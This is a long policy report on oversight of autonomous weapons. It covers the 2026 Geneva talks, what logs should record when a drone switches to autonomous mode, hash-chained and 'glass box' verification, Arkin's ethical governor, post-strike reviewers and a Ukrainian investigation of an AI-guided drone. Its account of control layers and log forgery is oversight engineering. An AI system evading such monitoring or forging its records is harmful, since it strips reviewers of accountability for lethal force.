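The brigade commander is almost certain that some attack will hit civilians, without knowing which. Knowing this is not the same as directing an attack at them, and a general who orders 200 artillery strikes is in much the same position. But the commander can't later call the mistake unforeseeable, and has a duty to reduce that 2% where feasible.

Schmitt and Thurnher are therefore right that there will almost always be a human decision to examine, although, as their critics point out, examining it will often not lead to a conviction. A new treaty could make states investigate and pay compensation more reliably, but states would also have to make careless activation a crime before they could punish it.

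### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. On September 4, 2026, their group of experts agreed on a set of "elements" for a possible future instrument. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is not binding.

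In den Bosch presented the elements the following week, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They begin with a description of the weapons. According to another UN transcript, he stated for the record hours before the adoption that this description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent. Like the Pentagon's directive, the description covers a weapon that chooses its own targets within a class, and treats a specific group that the attackers have selected differently.

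This reading covers the captain's drone, apparently even while an operator is flying it by hand, because the drone can search by itself. The directive allows the argument that such a drone is semi-autonomous because of how people intend to use it, but that argument would be much harder to make under this reading.

**Human judgement and control.** The elements require human judgement and control to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law, and they specify how people can exercise both. Italy's delegate said the control can be direct or indirect. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control, and that "must" in the text only restates duties a state already has. On that interpretation, the captain's choice of target profile, road and time could meet the requirement.

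The GGE on LAWS's draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), was more demanding than the adopted text. It called for a human to assess the legal obligations and for "due regard for ethical considerations". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the adopted text omits the ethical considerations. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, summarising a Washington Post report, says American and Russian diplomats also removed a requirement that a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike.

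France's delegate described the result as a combination of prohibitions and regulations. The elements restrict weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. For other weapons, they include measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

The December draft had listed practical limits much like those in the captain's written order. States were to restrict target types, duration, area and the number of attacks, keep the weapon within a defined perimeter, and ensure that someone could deactivate it in time or that it would disable itself. The draft also stated that a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. After the adoption, Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. France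 listed limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters among the subjects still missing. Human Rights Watch adds that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed.

The final elements also omit legal reviews of modified systems, which bear directly on the switch. The December draft asked states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, which would include an update that adds an autonomous search. France listed these reviews as missing from the final elements. The United States said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

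The adopted elements include measures on responsibility and accountability, but France wants more work on how to put them into practice. The December draft stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It also included provisions for displays that operators can understand, training, and effective ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. The day before the adoption, the chair presented a revised text in which he had shortened what appears to be the last paragraph of the accountability section to avoid "interfering in internal matters", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

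The editing depended partly on each delegation's resources. According to Fakti.bg, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours in closed session and brought far more lawyers than the others. The chair also made cuts for his own reasons, dropping one disputed paragraph because "shall" sounded like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

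The elements change little for a captain in the field. They create no new duty, and on the hardest question, whether the switch or each strike is the attack, the United States said that states still need to work out how the existing rules apply to these weapons. The elements are more useful as common ground, since states with views as different as Russia's and Austria's have now accepted that using autonomous weapons requires human judgement.

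### Two more years of talks

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from November 16 until before dawn on November 21. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to the Turkish news site Anews. It did not open negotiations on a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

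Russia opposes new restrictions. At the September meeting, its delegate argued that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, that no one had made a convincing case for new prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled during the conference.

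The United States also opposed a commitment to binding rules. It wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with smaller groups for legal and technical problems, and voluntary exchanges among states on how they carry out their obligations. It argues that the technology and military practice are changing quickly, so the rules have to rest on detailed knowledge of both. Israel also opposed binding rules. India favoured further discussion, warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states face different security conditions.

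About 100 states wanted binding rules soon. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, seven of them had formally proposed negotiations: Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Shpodareva reports that Ukraine, whose forces are testing how far to let drones choose targets, supported a protocol or was at least willing to accept one. Austria had argued in September that more discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements, and that letting each country interpret the law for itself could undermine the law.

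The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a treaty to go beyond existing law in two ways that would affect the switch. One rule would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. This would have prohibited the reported attack near Bakhmut. The other would allow autonomous attacks only on military objectives by nature. The captain could still use the weapon to search for army trucks, but not for civilian lorries that the enemy had borrowed. Neither rule would protect the flour truck, because the software classifies it as an army truck.

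In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no state has a veto, supported a call for negotiations. They could try to write a treaty outside the convention, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. South Africa, which wants negotiations, and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums. A separate treaty could be stricter and might come sooner, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

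## What should be recorded, and can the record be trusted?

The record of a switch to autonomous mode should let someone who was not there work out who ordered it, what that person knew and what the weapon did next. The Pentagon's public directive requires weapons to be auditable, but it does not expressly require anyone to log the switch. Engineers can make a stored record very hard to alter without detection, but they cannot ensure that it was true when it was made. A drone that explodes also usually destroys its own copy of the record.

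### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a captain's drone destroys a flour truck three kilometres from a bridge, although the written order limited the search to within two kilometres of it. The captain may have widened the area by radio, the operator may have typed "four" instead of "two", jamming may have given the drone a false position, or the software may have ignored the boundary. The wreck would look the same in all four cases, so a reviewer has to compare the order with the limits loaded into the drone, and the drone's position readings with the place where it struck.

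| What to record | Example from the captain's road | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The order and its author | The captain's order, the brigade's permission and the operator's name | Headquarters and control station |
| The time | Order at 13:50, activation at 14:00 | Control station and weapon |
| The software version | 4.2, with a code that identifies the exact program | Control station and weapon |
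| The limits | Two kilometres from the bridge, until 14:20, one attack | Control station (as typed) and weapon (as loaded) |
| What the commander's screen showed | The map, traffic reports and patrol positions | Control station, or headquarters if the commander is there |
| The state of the link | Working until 14:08:40, then lost | Control station and weapon |
| Each target selection | The picture, position, time and closeness of the match | Weapon, with copies to the control station while the link works |
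| Any stop command | Time sent and time received | Control station (sent) and weapon (received) |

Several entries should be logged both at the control station and on the drone, because differences between the two logs can help locate a fault. If the control station logged a stop command at 14:08:10, and the drone logged receiving it a second later but still struck at 14:08:20, something on the drone probably failed. If the drone logged no command, the fault was more likely in the communication link.

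Headquarters should also keep the reports that were available to the captain, because a recording of the captain's screen shows only what the captain opened. If the brigade knew that refugees were coming but the captain never opened the report, only the headquarters copy would show that the information was available.

The weapon should log the vehicles it rejected as well as those it selected. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether the software rejected nine flour trucks before attacking the tenth, or attacked the first one it saw.

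Long missions produce more material than anyone will read. Devitt suggests a logbook that compresses uneventful periods and highlights changes, such as lost sensors, unexpected surroundings or a use of force. This would suit a patrol at sea, but the software would determine which periods count as uneventful. The launcher on the hillside might log nothing when 200 refugees sat down beside the road, because its software did not classify any of them as an army truck. Saving an ordinary picture every minute, regardless of what the software detects, would add only 480 pictures in eight hours.

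### What present rules demand

The Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons requires designers to use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, to a degree that depends on the harm an unintended attack or outside interference could cause. It also requires the control screen to give operators "transparent feedback on system status". After a weapon's first operational tests, the Pentagon's director of operational testing decides what system data programmes must collect, and also sets standards for collecting data after fielding.

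None of these requirements guarantees a record of the switch to autonomous mode. A system can be auditable without saving the facts a reviewer will want, and a screen can display "autonomous" without the system saving any record of it. The data collected after testing are mainly for checking that changes have not made the weapon less safe. The testing director could insist on a log of every change of mode, but the directive does not expressly require one, or a record of who ordered the change.

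Adding such a log should be fairly easy. The directive defines an "operating state" as a variable, or set of variables, that reflects the status of the system. Software that tracks its own state can log each change.

Other American rules cover neighbouring subjects:

- The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor their operation and outcomes and correct them. People can monitor a weapon without keeping what they see. The memorandum also says that no company may materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which should help reviewers establish which version was running.
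- The Pentagon's 2021 guidance on responsible AI stresses "real-time monitoring", according to KJZZ, but this too can leave no record.
- A Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8 requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A reviewer could use this to trace how engineers built version 4.2, but not to find out who activated it.

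The Senate committee's defence bill would go further by requiring a record of the data and logic behind target selection. That record might not include the order that put the weapon into autonomous mode.

Altmann notes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks. That practice may carry over to autonomous mode without a new rule. But a crew that normally saves the video received at its control station will have nothing to save when no video arrives.

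### Arkin's responsibility advisor

One way to create a record is to make the operator accept the terms of the mission before launch. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a partly built prototype that does this, which they call a "responsibility advisor". It has five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, military identity number and date of latest training, and a server checks them.
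2. The operator selects a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. The screen presents each "obligation", meaning a rule about what the robot must attack on this mission. The operator accepts them one at a time and sees related cases from the news.
4. The screen presents any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, which the operator also has to accept.
5. The operator types his or her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

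The software then passes the rules to an "ethical governor", a part of the robot that permits or blocks each shot. The companion report, *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009), specifies that each rule must have a logical form for the machine, short and detailed descriptions in words, and a marker that shows whether it is active. Keeping these together would let a reviewer compare the sentence the operator accepted with the rule the robot applied. For example, the captain's order might forbid attacks "near the bus stop", while the machine's rule sets the distance at 10 metres instead of 100.

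The design has stricter rules for overriding the governor. To fire a shot the governor has blocked, two authorised people must each send a separate message, ideally the operator and his or her immediate superior. The operator must check off each rule the shot would violate. The system then logs the override and notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues expect people to think harder if they know this notice will be sent, but add that it may be wiser to leave out this kind of override. One person alone can stop a shot, without explaining why beforehand.

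In the software, an override reverses the governor's decision, whether that was "fire" or "do not fire". A reader couldn't tell from a log entry containing only the word "override" whether the override had permitted or prevented firing, so the record also has to include the governor's decision at that moment.

Arkin and colleagues tested the prototype with an experimenter playing a new user. In one scenario, Taliban fighters had gathered in a cemetery. The advisor correctly informed the user that the mission required attacks on such fighters but that the law prohibited firing near cultural property. In the other, based on video of an American helicopter attack in which the crew killed a wounded man, the advisor displayed the relevant rules on prisoners and casualties. The test showed that the right warnings appeared, but not that ordinary operators would read them or choose differently.

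An operator who launches ten missions a day may soon tick every box without reading it. Designers could record how long each page stayed open, since nobody can read a page of rules in half a second, but a longer time would prove only that the page was visible.

Arkin and colleagues also offer the typed name as an answer to the accountability gap, which they think can be closed if people openly accept responsibility at every stage. But if the software fails in a way nobody could have expected, having a name on record does not make it fair to blame that person. An operator under orders may also have had little freedom to refuse.

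### A sealed recorder for inspectors

Arkin's design creates evidence mainly for the force that owns the weapon. A foreign government or an inspector has a harder problem, because they must judge whether to trust the records that force hands over. An article in Lawfare calls the difficulty of verifying how forces use autonomous systems a major obstacle to restricting those systems.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, propose checking after a particular attack whether a person controlled it. Their proposal is for a treaty that would ban most autonomous attacks but allow remote operation. They think it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon has no autonomous option, because inspecting its software would be too intrusive. Altmann points out that even if a state allowed an inspection, it could load a different version of the software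 once the inspectors had left.

With their recorder, when an operator selects a target and orders an attack, the control station saves the video and other data on the operator's screen, the commands, and a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also saves codes for the responsible operator and commander. These codes might be stored in physical keys that each person has to guard and without which the weapon won't work.

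A device called a "glass box" then calculates a short code, known as a hash or digest, from this record and adds the time. It is called "glass" because, unlike with a black box, anyone may know how it works. If someone later changes even one bit of the record, its digest no longer matches. Gubrud and Altmann call the digest and time together a "use of force identifier".

The control station sends the identifier to a second glass box on the weapon, which also logs the time of the shot and a digest of the weapon's own data. The time logged at the control station must be earlier than the time of the shot, since otherwise the operator's command could not have caused it. The identifier's presence on the weapon also shows that the station and the weapon were in contact.

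Inspectors regularly collect the identifiers, while the state keeps the full records. To check later whether a person controlled an attack, inspectors ask for its record, recalculate the digest and compare it with the identifier they collected. Altmann suggests waiting months before asking, though not much longer than a year, so that the data no longer matter to the fighting. Inspectors could choose attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as those involving a reaction too fast for a person or a swarm that split into more groups than the available operators could have controlled.

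This system would need to change for the captain's drone, because it checks for a human command before each attack, and an attack in autonomous mode has none. The glass box could instead issue an identifier for the order to switch modes, and the drone would attach that identifier to every target it selected. A reviewer could then match each strike to an order and its limits. A missing identifier would show that a strike had no valid order.

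Cheating remains possible. A soldier could press "approve" for every target the software suggests, and the record would show a human command each time. A state could also use unregistered weapons without glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and Altmann wants researchers to study cheating systematically. Few have taken up the proposal. It originated at the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), whose *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* acknowledges that the work "has not received wide recognition".

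Digests can also identify software. CSET's *AI Verification* describes how inspectors could store a digest of a system's approved code and use it to check whether the system still complies. If the drone calculated a digest of its installed program at the moment of the switch, a reviewer could check whether the program was the version the lawyers had examined. A separate chip should do the calculation, because altered software could report the old digest.

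### A log outside the targeting software

In a 2026 article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the researcher Burak Oktenli proposes a control layer between an autonomous system and its actions. The layer would check whether each action has permission, and he wants it to be something "an after-action review can read". He does not list what its log should contain.

For each proposed action, the layer he describes would have to determine whether the system may act, must hand the decision to a person, must wait or must abort. The main entries in a useful log would therefore be the proposed action, the permission the layer checked for and which of the four outcomes followed. If the layer held a strike for a person's approval, the log would also need the person's answer and how long it took.

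Oktenli warns that a sequence of actions can cause harm even if each seems harmless. A drone might extend its circuit slightly, fly lower and reclassify a vehicle, all within its permissions, and then attack the wrong truck. A reviewer would need a record of those earlier steps as well as the final shot. The layer is well placed to keep this record because it sits outside the AI model, so the model's misjudgement of a truck, or an enemy's manipulation of the model, won't necessarily affect the log.

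### Three entries in a chain

A digest protects one record, but a switch record has many entries, and a dishonest officer might want to change just one. In a hash chain, the digest of each entry also depends on the digest before it:

*d*ₙ = *H*(*d*ₙ₋₁, *x*ₙ)

Here *x*ₙ is entry number *n*, *d*ₙ is its digest and *H* is the hash function, the rule that calculates digests. A toy version is simple enough to work by hand:

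*d*ₙ = remainder of (7*d*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ) ÷ 97, starting from *d*₀ = 0

Suppose the captain's permission expired at 14:20, but a fault kept the drone searching. It selected a truck at 14:22 and struck it at 14:23. The log stored these three times as numbers. Someone later changed the expiry time to 14:30 to make the strike appear authorised.

| Entry | Original | Digest | After the change | New digest |
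|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permission expires | 1420 | 62 | 1430 | 72 |
| 2. Drone selects the truck | 1422 | 13 | 1422 | 83 |
| 3. Drone strikes | 1423 | 59 | 1423 | 64 |

For the original second entry, for example, 7 × 62 + 1422 = 1856, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 97.

If the forger changes only the expiry time, a reviewer calculates 72 for the first digest but finds 62 in the log. If the forger then replaces the 62 with 72, the second digest is wrong, because it should now be 83 instead of 13. The forger has to recalculate the whole chain, which changes the final digest to 64. This does not match the original final digest, 59, which headquarters will have if it received it soon after the strike.

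The copy at headquarters is essential because without it, anyone who controls the whole log could rewrite it from the beginning undetected. A forger could also delete the last entry, leaving a shorter chain that is still consistent. Headquarters would notice because its digest covers three entries and the log has only two.

The toy formula has 97 possible digests, so a forger could easily find a false entry with the same digest as the real one. SHA-256, a common hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, or about 10⁷⁷. The method works only if forgers cannot find a second entry with the same digest, so a force must be able to replace the function if researchers find a weakness in it.

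A chain can't prove that an entry was true when it was written. If the captain said 14:20 and the operator typed 14:30 before take-off, every digest would match and the log would preserve the wrong time. The digests would also match if a lieutenant used the captain's key, the drone's clock was slow, or the software labelled the flour truck an army truck. To catch such errors, a reviewer needs separate evidence, such as a recording of the captain's radio order or the report of the observer by the quarry.

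The chain also doesn't prevent a unit from forging its log before the first digest reaches headquarters. The unit has up to a day to invent a consistent log if it sends digests daily, but only about a minute if it sends them every minute.

### Twenty minutes of video

Video is much harder to preserve than a list of times. A drone that records 20 minutes at 5 megabits per second produces:

20 × 60 × 5 = 6,000 megabits = 750 megabytes

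An ordinary memory card can hold that, but the video also has to reach someone. If the enemy jams the drone's link completely, the drone can't send it. If jamming leaves only 50 kilobits per second, sending it would take about 33 hours, while the drone's battery lasts 45 minutes. And a loitering munition that hits its target does not return with the card.

While the link works, the control station receives the drone's video and can save it. Ukraine's battlefield software Delta already includes live video streaming, according to CSIS, so a copy can be stored far from the drone before it explodes. The end of the attack is harder to record. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that on many drones in the war in Ukraine, AI takes control for the last 500 metres. Links often fail at that stage, so the saved video may stop just before the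 moment the reviewer most wants to see.

A weak link can carry the most useful parts of the record if the drone sends them in the right order. At 50 kilobits per second, a one-kilobyte text entry with the time, position and target class takes 0.16 seconds, and a 100-kilobyte still picture of the selected truck takes 16 seconds. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes and takes about five milliseconds, but if the video is destroyed with the drone, there is nothing to check its digest against.

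Altmann proposes a similar arrangement for weapons that destroy themselves when they attack. The weapon immediately sends the control station its data from before the attack, and the station stores the data and calculates both digests. He says the rules for such weapons still need work. The arrangement also depends on a link to the station, so it can't work for a drone that a crew deliberately sends out without one.

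For that drone, the force can at least keep a record at the launch station of the order and its author, the limits loaded onto the drone, the software digest and the launch time. A reviewer could then judge whether the captain gave the drone a reasonable task. Without sensor data, though, nobody could establish whether the truck it hit resembled the target profile or whether people were standing beside it.

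### Four objections

Altmann considers the extra cost of recording negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons, because forces already record their attacks and the software for digests is widely used. This is convincing for a large drone that returns to base, but less so for a small one that flies once, since a recorder tough enough to survive the explosion might cost more than the drone.

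Records kept on the ground avoid most of this expense. CSIS reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If it used 300,000 and kept 750 megabytes for each, it would need 225 terabytes of new storage every month, which is large but manageable. If each minimal record takes five kilobytes, 300,000 would take 1.5 gigabytes. The records would also give a force the data it needs to learn where its autonomous systems fail, which is why CSIS wants the US military to analyse missions systematically afterwards.

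**Capture.** An enemy who picks up a crashed drone might find names, launch positions and the times of other missions in its log. Engineers can reduce this danger by storing code numbers instead of names, and by encrypting each entry with a key that cannot decrypt it. The decryption key stays at headquarters. The enemy may still be able to extract the target profile from the drone's software, whether or not the drone keeps a log.

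States will not want to show inspectors how their weapons choose targets. Gubrud and Altmann answer that inspectors would hold only digests, which would look like gibberish even to a spy who stole them. This is true for a long video, but a spy could identify a short entry by guessing likely orders, calculating their digests and looking for a match. Adding a secret random number to each entry before calculating its digest prevents this.

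Gubrud and Altmann also want states to be able to reveal only part of a record. Each part then needs its own digest, because blacking out one name would change a digest of the whole record.

A state can still refuse to hand over anything. Refusal would look suspicious, but it would have legal consequences only if the state had accepted a duty to cooperate, and many arms-control agreements impose little such duty. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University analysed 128 such agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons the agreements regulate have no oversight. Altmann suggests that, while there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, states could voluntarily give their digests to a trusted intermediary, who could later confirm that a recording was authentic. States that expect false accusations would have a reason to do so. Armed groups and criminals would probably keep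 no records.

**Defensive recording.** Officers who expect a reviewer to read every word may write to satisfy the reviewer. The captain might paste the same paragraph about civilian risk into each order, or ask a lawyer to approve decisions that don't need legal approval. Worse, the captain might avoid asking about refugees because the answer would go into the record.

Automatic records reduce the first problem. If the system saves the map, the limits and the traffic reports, the captain needs to add only a sentence or two on why autonomous mode was necessary, and a reviewer can compare that reason with the state of the link. The headquarters copy of available reports helps with the second problem, because it shows what the captain could have learned by asking. But keeping that copy may also lead staff officers to send the captain every report they have, so that nobody can accuse them of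 holding one back. The captain could then miss the report about the refugees among dozens of others.

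## Who reviews the decision afterwards?

The first people to review a switch to autonomous mode are usually the ones who made it, and often nobody else ever does. Superiors, inspectors, legislators, courts and foreign investigators can all look at it again. In general, the further a reviewer is from the unit, the more independent the review and the harder it is to get the records. For an American strike, the main possibilities are these:

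| Reviewer | What starts the review | Records it can compel | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit, in an after-action review | The end of a mission | Only what the unit already holds | Nothing |
| A command investigation | A commander's order, usually after a suspected mistake | The command's records and its troops' accounts | Sometimes a summary or a redacted report |
| A civilian-harm assessment | A report of harm, including one from the public | None independently, since it relies on the commands' records | A yearly count of civilian casualties |
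| The Pentagon's inspector general | The inspector's own decision, a complaint or a request from Congress | Almost any Pentagon record | Reports, with secret passages removed |
| Congress | A reporting deadline or a committee's decision | Documents and witnesses, by subpoena | Hearings and some documents |
| National courts | A criminal charge or a lawsuit | Evidence for the case, within secrecy rules | Judgments |
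| International investigators | A UN mandate or a prosecutor's case | Little, unless the state cooperates | UN reports and court judgments |

### The unit and its superiors

Suppose the captain's drone has destroyed the village cooperative's flour truck. That evening the captain, the operator and the observer hold an after-action review. Its aim is to do better next time, and people speak more freely if nobody will punish them for it. The review is therefore better suited to discovering that the search box was too long than to deciding whether the captain should have ordered the search.

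A command investigation is more formal. The brigade commander can appoint an officer from outside the captain's unit, who can demand the control station's log and question everyone involved, though troops may refuse to incriminate themselves. But the captain acted under the brigade commander's written permission, so the commander who appoints the investigator may have made the worst mistake. A higher headquarters can run the inquiry instead, as US Central Command did after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

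The military may not release its findings for a long time. On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, a US airstrike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. The Pentagon opened an investigation, but it had not released the results when ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) appeared in August. Early reports on the investigation attributed the strike to outdated intelligence.

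Nobody will order an investigation if the brigade doesn't know anything went wrong. If the link failed just before impact, the log may record only that the drone attacked an army truck. The villagers know whose truck it was, so the military needs a way to hear from them.

### A civilian-harm system with few staff

Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to give the public a way to report them. The current policy, Instruction 3000.17, dates from December 2023. It was part of a 2022 plan with 133 actions under 11 objectives.

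A May report by the DoD Inspector General (2026) describes how that plan stalled. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. A database with a standard format for incidents was due to open in October. But in February 2025, the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed to abolish or shrink the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports commands with research, training and analysis. The Army also wanted to scrap the plan and the instruction.

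Hegseth had announced no decision on these proposals by April 2026, yet much of the work had already stopped. The Army had ended funding for the database, and the steering committee had not met since December 2024. According to ProPublica, the staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command's team shrank from 16 people to one, although the command's leaders had warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets.

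According to The Intercept (2026), the top US commander in the Iran war said in May that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The abandoned database could have helped to corroborate them. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that the centre shrank from 40 staff to nine, and that those who remain say they may not investigate incidents like the one in Minab.

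The Pentagon denies giving up on the work. At a House hearing covered in Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, told him the Army was breaking the law. According to Turse's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

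A partial revival is possible. ProPublica reports that in April the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed a staff of 70 to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. The centre would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. For now, the instruction and the laws behind it remain in force, but the Inspector General found that the Pentagon lacks many of the people and tools needed to carry them out.

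The villagers could therefore still report the strike on the flour truck, but without the database designed for such reports, somebody would have to match the date and place to a brigade's log. Even a fully staffed assessment might establish only that an American weapon killed the driver. The Pentagon reported 153 civilian deaths for 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), but that total left out deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. A total like this can't show whether autonomous attacks harm civilians more often than others. If each assessment recorded the weapon's mode, somebody could at least start counting the civilians harmed in each mode.

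### The inspector general

The inspector general can examine a system even when no single command wants to. The office began its evaluation of the civilian-harm plan on its own initiative at the end of 2024, according to Just Security. The law gives it wide access to Pentagon records, but the defence secretary can halt an inquiry that involves sensitive matters such as operational plans, and must then explain the decision to Congress.

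An inspector general's office is better suited to reviewing patterns across many decisions than a single strike. On May 11 the DoD Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of how Southern Command, which covers Latin America, chooses and attacks targets. A similar evaluation could compare 50 orders from several brigades to switch weapons to autonomous mode, and find that nearly all contain the same paragraph about civilian risk.

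But the inspector general can't force anyone to act on the findings. The policy office rejected the recommendation to write a plan for complying with the law, and the Joint Staff offered no action that met the recommendation addressed to it. There are also doubts about the office's independence. President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general, and Just Security reports concern about the successor's earlier ties to the administration.

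### What Congress receives

Congress requires the Pentagon to notify it of waivers and of changes to Directive 3000.09. Section 1066 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 also requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year, through the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

Each annual report must list the weapons that senior officials approved, those that received waivers, those still under review and those that failed, according to DefenseScoop (2024), which described the provision before it became law. The first report covers the earlier period the defence secretary considers relevant, and each later report covers the time since the last one, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*. The waiver provision that AGORA reproduces would add waivers of "any legal review" to the list. A waiver of that kind would be remarkable, because the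 directive still requires a legal review when senior review is waived.

The annual reporting requirement began in December 2024, so at least one report should exist by now, but none appears to be public. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the requirement without mentioning a delivered report, and noted that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing such weapons. The committees may have an unpublished report. The law lets the Pentagon put details in a classified annex, and even an unclassified document can stay unpublished, as the revised targeting doctrine has.

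Congress should also receive an explanation within 30 days of any new version of the directive. No such notice is public for the rewrite either, so it is unclear whether Congress received one.

These reports would help check whether a weapon skipped its senior review, but they would reveal little about the captain's decision because they list weapons rather than attacks. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would be more useful for reviewing that decision because, according to NOTUS, it would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July in protest over the war with Iran.

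Congress can't enforce a reporting duty in law if the Pentagon ignores it. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that Congress has to use its other powers, such as withholding money, holding hearings or even impeaching officials. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). They could begin by asking for the section 1066 reports.

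### Courts and foreign investigators

A court-martial can compel witnesses and documents, but only after someone in the military has brought a charge. Victims can sue, but American judges are reluctant to second-guess military decisions. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to hear a claim by the owners of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory destroyed by US missiles in 1998, holding that the decision to strike belonged to the elected branches of government. A court would probably dismiss a suit by the driver's family on similar grounds, without examining who ordered the autonomous search.

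Foreign and international investigators can start without the attacker's permission, but they can rarely obtain its files. Ukrainian prosecutors can open a case against a Russian officer and examine the place where a drone hit, but they can't order a Russian headquarters to hand over its mission data. The International Criminal Court has the same difficulty with Russia. UN Security Council panels that monitor sanctions can visit sites, interview witnesses and publish their findings, but they too depend on what states choose to show them.

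### Zaporizhzhia, July 6, 2026

About six Molniyas, a cheap type of small Russian fixed-wing drone, flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia that day without transmitting any radio signals. One was heading for a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get around a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, died of their injuries.

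Ukrainian investigators had to work from wreckage, including drones that had failed to explode. They had no Russian orders, no operator's log and nobody from the launching unit to question. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times investigation, describes what they found.

The first clue was that the drones carried cameras but no antennas, so no remote pilot could have chosen the final target by radio. Software may have chosen it, but a drone without an antenna can also fly to preset coordinates or receive commands through a fibre-optic cable.

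The drones contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer made by the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from the newspaper's photographs and said that it does not sell the computer in Russia, though resellers offer it widely. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But the same computer could also run a target lock or navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures.

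The most important evidence was the software. The module was unencrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course. Ukrainian officials say they could also read code showing what kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone that flies only to coordinates does not need such a list, so the investigators concluded that the software had chosen what to hit at the station.

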